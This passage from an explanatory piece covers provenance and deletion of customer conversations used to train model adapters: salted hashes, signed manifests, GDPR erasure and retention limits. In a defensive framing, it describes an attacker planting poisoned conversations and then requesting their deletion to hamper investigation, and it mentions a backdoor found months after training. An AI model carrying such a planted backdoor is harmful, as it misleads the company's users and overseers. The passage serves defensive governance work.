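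The hash of a short text can reveal the text, because someone can hash every likely text and look for a match. An eight-digit order number has only 100 million possibilities, which a computer can try in seconds or minutes. The company should therefore add a long random number to each conversation before hashing it, and delete that number together with the text. The manifest should contain one hash per conversation, and the company should sign the list of hashes, so that it can delete one conversation and still check that nobody has altered the rest.

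Deletion can make an attack harder to investigate. An attacker who planted 100 conversations could ask the company to erase them before anyone examines them. The company can keep the screening results and counts of what it deleted, and look into a sudden rise in deletion requests from new accounts. The GDPR has exceptions to erasure, such as for data a company needs for legal claims, but the company must justify them case by case and can't use them to keep everything.

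Old adapters are the hardest to deal with, because a deleted conversation still influences the copies kept for rollback. Those copies need an expiry date. The company might keep adapters and training text for six months, and the graph and test results for several years. If it discovered a backdoor after nine months, staff could work out which versions had been exposed but could no longer read the conversations that caused it.
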